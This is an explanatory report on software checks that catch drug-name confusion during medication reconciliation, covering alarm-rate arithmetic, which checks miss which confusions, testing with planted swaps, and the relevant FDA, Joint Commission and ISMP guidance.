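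The pharmacy may also have made the original mistake, as it did for the man with poison ivy. *Detecting Potential Medication Selection Errors During Outpatient Pharmacy Processing of Electronic Prescriptions* describes a program that can catch this by using RxNorm codes to compare what the doctor prescribed with what a mail-order pharmacy dispensed. The program found mismatches in 550 of 527,009 cases, or about one per thousand. Some were wrong drugs, and others were package codes that the program could not identify. An earlier study had found a mismatch rate of 3.4%, mostly at community pharmacies, so there could be many more mismatches to review elsewhere.

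This comparison can work with few alarms because a prescription and its dispensing record are supposed to agree, whereas home and hospital lists often differ for good reasons. A hospital could run the same check if it could obtain both the original prescription and the pharmacy's record. Otherwise, the best evidence would be the patient's account of what the tablets are for.

The diagnosis check can miss a mix-up between two drugs of the same class. If the woman takes nicardipine and the doctor orders nifedipine by mistake, the check finds nothing wrong, because both drugs lower blood pressure. The name comparison still matches the two names, but it cannot distinguish a slip from a deliberate substitution. The Joint Commission requires hospitals to follow written substitution protocols during drug shortages, and the program could look up whether any current protocol covers this change. If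 none does, the pharmacist should ask the doctor.

A language model can also hide the error by "correcting" a misspelled name. Suppose the woman's handwritten list says "hydrolazine", which is one letter away from hydralazine and two from hydroxyzine. A model that has already read the order for hydroxyzine might choose hydroxyzine because it fits the rest of the record. The lists would then agree, although the patient's list was nearly right. As with "tiazepam", the model should read the home list before it receives the orders, and a person should settle any inexact match.

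### The arithmetic of rare errors

Suppose 14 of 10,000 orders name the wrong drug, and a check flags 90% of the wrong orders and 1% of the correct ones. The 90% figure is generous for a name check, because many wrong-drug errors involve names that are not alike.

- Wrong orders flagged: 14 × 0.90 = 12.6
- Correct orders flagged: 9,986 × 0.01 ≈ 99.9
- Share of alarms that are true: 12.6 / (12.6 + 99.9) ≈ 11%

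The check catches about 13 errors, misses one or two, and raises 100 false alarms. If each alarm took 3.3 minutes to review, as in the Illinois study of old records, pharmacists would spend about half an hour per error caught. That may well be worthwhile, because in a hospital dispensing study that Lambert (2022) cites, wrong drugs made up about 11% of errors but 36% of adverse drug events.

Reducing false alarms would help more than catching the last few errors. Perfect sensitivity would catch 1.4 more errors but leave all 100 false alarms. Halving the false alarms would raise the share of alarms that are true from 11% to 20%.

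A second check helps a lot if the two checks make mistakes independently. Before any alarm, the odds that an order is wrong are 14 to 9,986, or about 1 to 713. An alarm is 90 times as likely on a wrong order as on a correct one (90% against 1%), so it raises the odds to about 1 to 8. A second, independent alarm with the same rates multiplies the odds by 90 again, to about 11 to 1.

| When the system raises an alarm | Wrong orders caught, of 14 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
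|---|---|---|---|
| One check flags the order (no second check) | 12.6 | 100 | 11% |
| Both checks flag the order | 11.3 | 1 | 92% |
| Either check flags the order | 13.9 | 199 | 7% |

Real diagnosis checks are much weaker than this, because problem lists are incomplete. If a diagnosis check flags 60% of wrong orders and 10% of correct ones, it is more useful for sorting the name check's alarms than for suppressing them. It would also flag about 18 of the roughly 112 alarms, and 43% of those 18 would be real errors. The other 95 would include about five real errors, which is too many to discard, but finding them wouldn't justify interrupting a doctor 95 times.

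All these figures assume that the two checks err independently, which is not true when both read the same faulty source. Suppose that for 4 of the 14 wrong orders, a nurse has already put the wrong name on the home list. No check that relies on the home list can catch those four.

| Checks, with an alarm if either flags the order | Caught, of the 4 hidden errors | Caught, of the other 10 | Total |
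|---|---|---|---|
| One check on the home list (90%) | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Two checks on the home list (90% each) | 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| One on the home list (90%), one on the pharmacy record (60%) | 2.4 | 9.6 | 12 |

A mediocre check with its own source of information therefore adds more than an excellent one that repeats an existing source.

Shared sources also weaken the protection against false alarms. If half of the 100 false alarms come from diagnoses missing from the problem list, and both checks use that list, requiring both to agree would still leave about 50 false alarms. About 18% of the alarms would then be true, compared with 92% if the checks were independent.

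### Which check catches which confusion

No single check covers every kind of drug-name confusion, and each has unintended effects. The table lists the seven patterns of similar names and three ways a comparison of lists can miss a wrong name or product.

| Confusion | Check that can catch it | Check that misses it | New failure the useful check can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same opening letters: hydralazine, hydroxyzine | Name-aware comparison, diagnosis check | Barcode scan, if the order is wrong | Questioning a deliberate change of drug |
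| Same stem: nicardipine, nifedipine | Name-aware comparison | Diagnosis check | Questioning a hospital's usual substitute |
| Brand against generic: Klonopin, clonidine | Comparison by ingredient | Comparison of generic spellings only | Wrong ingredient for an unfamiliar brand |
| Lost modifier: Effexor, Effexor XR | Comparison of form and frequency | Comparison by ingredient | Alarm when someone merely left out "XR" |
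| One brand, several ingredients: Dulcolax | Reading the package | Any comparison of names | A confident record of the wrong package, if software misreads it |
| Alike when spoken: cetirizine, sertraline | Sound score, diagnosis check | Spelling score | More false alarms from harmless pairs |
| One brand, different countries: Dilacor | Package and country of purchase | Lookup in an American catalogue | Delay while staff identify a foreign product |
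| Same wrong name on both lists | Outside pharmacy record | Comparison of the two lists | Restarting a drug that a doctor had stopped |
| Misspelling: "tiazepam" | Exact lookup, then strength and purpose | Comparison after automatic correction | Extra questions about harmless misspellings |
| Wrong product from the shelf: midodrine for minoxidil | Barcode scan | Any check of the order alone | False reassurance when the order itself is wrong |

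The outside pharmacy record can show the right name when both hospital lists are wrong, but it may include a drug that the patient's doctor stopped last month. So the program should show when the drug was last supplied and prompt the user to check whether the patient still takes it.

### What should interrupt and what should wait

An alarm should interrupt the doctor only if separate sources point to a swap and the patient might otherwise take the wrong drug before a pharmacist reviews the order. The original hydralazine case meets both conditions. The screen could show the home medication entry, the order, the last supply of hydralazine and the fact that no reason is recorded for hydroxyzine, then prompt the doctor to say what hydroxyzine is for.

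If the doctor answers "itching", the order may be right, but the program should still ask whether the doctor meant to stop hydralazine. Otherwise, one answer would clear both differences, and a forgotten blood-pressure drug would go unnoticed. In an emergency, the doctor should be able to go ahead at once, and the program should send the unanswered question to the pharmacist.

Weaker suspicions, such as most pairs from the same class and similar names with no other evidence of a swap, can wait until the pharmacist verifies the order. The pharmacist's screen could rank them by likely harm and by how rarely the hospital uses the ordered drug. A drug that could kill after one mistaken dose should go to the top, and might justify interrupting the doctor on weaker evidence.

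Misspelt names on a home list should prompt a question straight away, because the nurse may still be with the patient. A pharmacist who finds "hydrolazine" six hours later may have nobody to ask which drug was meant.

Without a person's decision, the software should never:

- change a drug's name on the home list or in an order, because a mismatch may be deliberate;
- delete the original spelling, which may be the only evidence of a mistake;
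- cancel an order or start a new one;
- add a diagnosis that justifies an order, because that would disable the diagnosis check;
- mark a difference as resolved.

These limits fit the approach the FDA is considering for generative AI. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, explains that the agency would judge risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting by itself, and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Automatically replacing a drug would rank high on both measures.

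### Testing with planted swaps

Testers need medication lists with known errors to measure how many a check catches. A hospital could take past admissions where a pharmacist had established a reliable medication history, remove the patients' identities, and replace some drugs with the ones they are paired with on the ISMP list. It should make each swap in both directions, since hydroxyzine in place of hydralazine may be easier to catch than the reverse.

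Where the testers put the wrong name matters as much as which name they choose:

| Place of the wrong name | What the program should do |
|---|---|
| The order only | Join the omission and addition into one suspected swap |
| The home list and the order | Find the conflict with the pharmacy record |
| The home list, the order and the pharmacy record | Ask about the drug's purpose if no condition fits |
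| A misspelling close to two drugs | Ask which drug the patient takes |

A test that planted errors only in orders would make almost any list comparison look good. The test also needs unaltered lists, including some on which a doctor deliberately replaced one drug with another that has a similar name. If a program flagged every similar pair, the results would then show its false alarms as well as the errors it caught.

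Testers should hold some pairs back from development so that nobody can adjust the program to catch them. The ISMP list is public, and a language model may have learned from its training text that hydralazine and hydroxyzine are known to be confused. Pairs from the hospital's own incident reports would be a fairer test, as would documented mix-ups missing from the list, such as amlodipine and amiodarone.

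Holding back individual pairs is not quite enough. If developers work with hydroxyzine and hydralazine, and the test includes hydroxyzine and hydromorphone, the program may have learned to flag any pair that includes hydroxyzine. A stricter test would hold back all the pairs that involve certain drugs.

Testing about 400 planted swaps would measure a sensitivity near 90% to within 3 percentage points. Testing 10,000 correct orders would measure a false-alarm rate of 1% to within about 0.2 points. The hospital should then combine these two rates with its own rate of wrong-drug orders, as in the arithmetic above. The share of true alarms in the test would not show what share to expect in practice, because the testers chose how many errors to plant.

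### Running silently before launch

Planted swaps can be easier to catch than real ones, so the next step is to run the program on live orders without showing its alarms to the staff treating the patients. This shows how many alarms each ward would get and what causes the false ones. A pharmacist outside the trial should read the most serious alarms the same day, because it would be wrong to ignore a warning that a patient was about to take a dangerous drug.

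Silent running is much worse at measuring missed errors. With the figures above, only about one in 7,000 unflagged orders would be wrong, so a pharmacist who reviewed 1,000 of them would probably find no errors.

Taking a complete, independent medication history for every patient would be more reliable but would take a lot of staff time. Checking 10,000 orders, at 20 per admission, would require 500 histories, or about 460 hours at the Swiss trial's 55 minutes per patient. Staff would find only about 14 wrong drugs. Even if the program had flagged 13 of them, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 66% to nearly 100%. Hospitals will therefore have to rely mainly on planted swaps to estimate sensitivity, and on silent running to estimate false alarms.

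If the hospital changes the alarm threshold after seeing the results, it should test the final version on new orders. Otherwise the program will look better than it is, because the staff chose the threshold that suited the original orders.

### Measuring the effect after launch

The hospital could introduce the check one ward at a time, in random order, and compare wards with and without it during the same months. The most important result is the number of wrong drugs that reach patients, but this is hard to count. A study would need about 34,000 orders with the check and as many without to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 14 to 7 wrong orders per 10,000. Someone would also have to find out which drug each prescriber had meant.

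This may partly explain why few safeguards have good evidence behind them. In 2014, *Indication Alerts Intercept Drug Name Confusion Errors during Computerized Entry* noted that few interventions had convincingly shown a lasting reduction in wrong-drug errors, especially at the point of prescribing.

Some smaller measures are more practical:

- the share of alarms that a pharmacist confirms as real errors;
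- the share of correct alarms that staff dismiss;
- the number of correct orders that someone changes to the wrong drug after a false alarm;
- the share of planted test errors that staff catch when the program raises no alarm.

The third measure could determine whether the check does more good than harm. With 13 catches and 100 false alarms, the check breaks even at about one wrong change for every eight false alarms.

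Automatic counts of orders that doctors retract and replace can add to these measures, though they are better at finding orders for the wrong patient than orders for the wrong drug. A tool that uses orders that clinicians void may be more accurate. *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* reports that the tool detected medication-ordering errors with positive predictive values of 78% and 93%.

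### Keeping the names up to date

New drugs create new pairs of names that can be confused, and a language model may not know a drug that went on sale after its training. It might treat the name as a misspelling and replace it with an older drug's name. When the hospital starts stocking a drug, staff should add its brand and generic names to the catalogue, find the most similar existing names, and run a new test that includes deliberate swaps between them.

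Discontinued brand names, such as the Versed that the nurse in Nashville searched for, have to stay in the catalogue too, marked as old and linked to the current drug.

The hospital should repeat the whole test whenever the supplier changes the model, its instructions or the drug database. A new version could be better overall and still miss pairs that the old one caught. Christian Hartman gives similar advice about updates in Medical Economics' *Why 'off-the-shelf' general-purpose LLMs aren't fit for medication use cases* (2026), and argues that general-purpose models need a link to continuously updated drug information. Hartman works for Wolters Kluwer, which sells such information, but the point is sound. Hartman also suggests asking suppliers to demonstrate that their system declines requests it was not designed for. For a name check, a hospital could enter an invented drug name such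 as dimicillin and see whether the program reports that it cannot find the name.

### FDA rules on decision-support software

In the United States, software that helps clinicians make decisions can count as a medical device, but Congress exempted some of it in 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is nonbinding guidance that explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, makes a minor correction to one from 6 January, which, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), replaced guidance from 2022.

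The guidance lists medication reconciliation notices among its examples of software that is not a device, provided they meet all four of the law's criteria. The right-hand column below applies the guidance to features a name check might have.

| Criterion | How a name check could meet it | Feature that would probably fail |
|---|---|---|
| Does not analyse medical images or signals | Use written names, doses and diagnoses | Identifying a tablet from a photograph |
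| Uses medical information about the patient or from accepted sources | Use the patient's record and official drug labels | Relying on drug facts that nobody has verified |
| Supports a health professional's decision | Ask the doctor what hydroxyzine is for | Advising the patient directly, or replacing the order |
| Lets the professional review the basis independently | Show both entries and the evidence of a swap | Giving a warning without reasons |

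The FDA considers a photograph a medical image if software analyses it for a medical purpose, even if it wasn't taken for one. A pill-recognition feature could therefore be a medical device even if the rest of the program is not. The agency has a separate policy for products that combine device and non-device functions.

To meet the last criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software works, what data they used and how they validated it. The software should also flag missing or unexpected information. A name check should therefore flag a missing pharmacy record, because a clinician might otherwise assume that the record agreed with the order. One device example in the guidance fails this criterion partly because users cannot tell whether the developers tested it on separate data from what they used to build it. This is another reason to hold back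 some drug pairs for testing and report the results for them.

Software for urgent decisions does not meet the last criterion, because users would have too little time to review its reasoning. According to the guidance, automation bias also increases under time pressure. Users would normally have enough time during routine reconciliation at admission, but probably not when using a check designed for resuscitation drugs.

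The January guidance is also less strict about software that offers a single recommendation. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other requirements, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. A program that suggested only hydralazine might qualify, though asking the doctor what the drug is for would still be safer.

If a name check is not a device, the FDA does not review it before sale, so the hospital has more reason to test it. The rules for generative AI may also change. In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The paper sets no new requirements, but the agency asked for comments on assessing risk, evaluating products before sale and monitoring them afterwards. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that more than 500 comments followed, with widely differing advice.

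### Joint Commission and ISMP guidance

Accreditation requires medication reconciliation. The Joint Commission's current goals for hospitals replaced the National Patient Safety Goals on 1 January 2026. The change added no new requirements, according to OR Manager's *Joint Commission releases National Performance Goal briefs* (2025). Nursing homes still follow the older format, under the Joint Commission's *National Patient Safety Goals* (2025).

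The hospital goals do not require a name check. They assign the comparison to a qualified individual, so software can prepare the work, but a named person should remain responsible for it. They also require written medication information for patients at discharge, and give a drug's purpose as an example of what to include. If the woman's discharge sheet listed "hydroxyzine, for itching", she would have a last chance to tell staff that she has no itching.

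Guidance on AI is separate and voluntary. In September 2025, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which works with hospitals and technology companies, issued *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. It advises hospitals to:

- ask suppliers how they tested a tool, and whether they will validate it on a sample that resembles the hospital's own patients;
- check tools that influence clinical decisions more often than administrative ones;
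- arrange to hear about model updates that might require an extra test;
- report AI-related errors and near misses confidentially to an independent organisation, so that other hospitals can learn from them.

A name check influences clinical decisions, so it needs to be checked frequently. Confidential reporting would be especially useful because many hospitals may use the same model, and one hospital might see a particular wrong correction only once.

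The Joint Commission announced a voluntary certification in responsible AI use on 1 June 2026, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Hospitals face a new test of artificial intelligence governance* (2026). The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) points out that the certification assesses how an organisation governs AI and does not cover individual products. A certified hospital could therefore still have a poor drug-name check.

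ISMP's advice is the most specific to drug names, though it is also voluntary. NCPA's *ISMP issues updated guidelines to improve safety in electronic communication about medications* (2025) describes an August 2025 update on how systems should display drug names and how to build safer search tools. ISMP has issued 15 best practices for hospitals for 2026 and 2027, three of them new, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *15 hospital best practices for medication safety*. ECRI, the patient-safety organisation that ISMP belongs to, has asked clinicians across the United States to report incidents involving AI, according to ISMP's news page. A report about a name check would be most useful if it included the original entry, the name the software chose and the version of the model.
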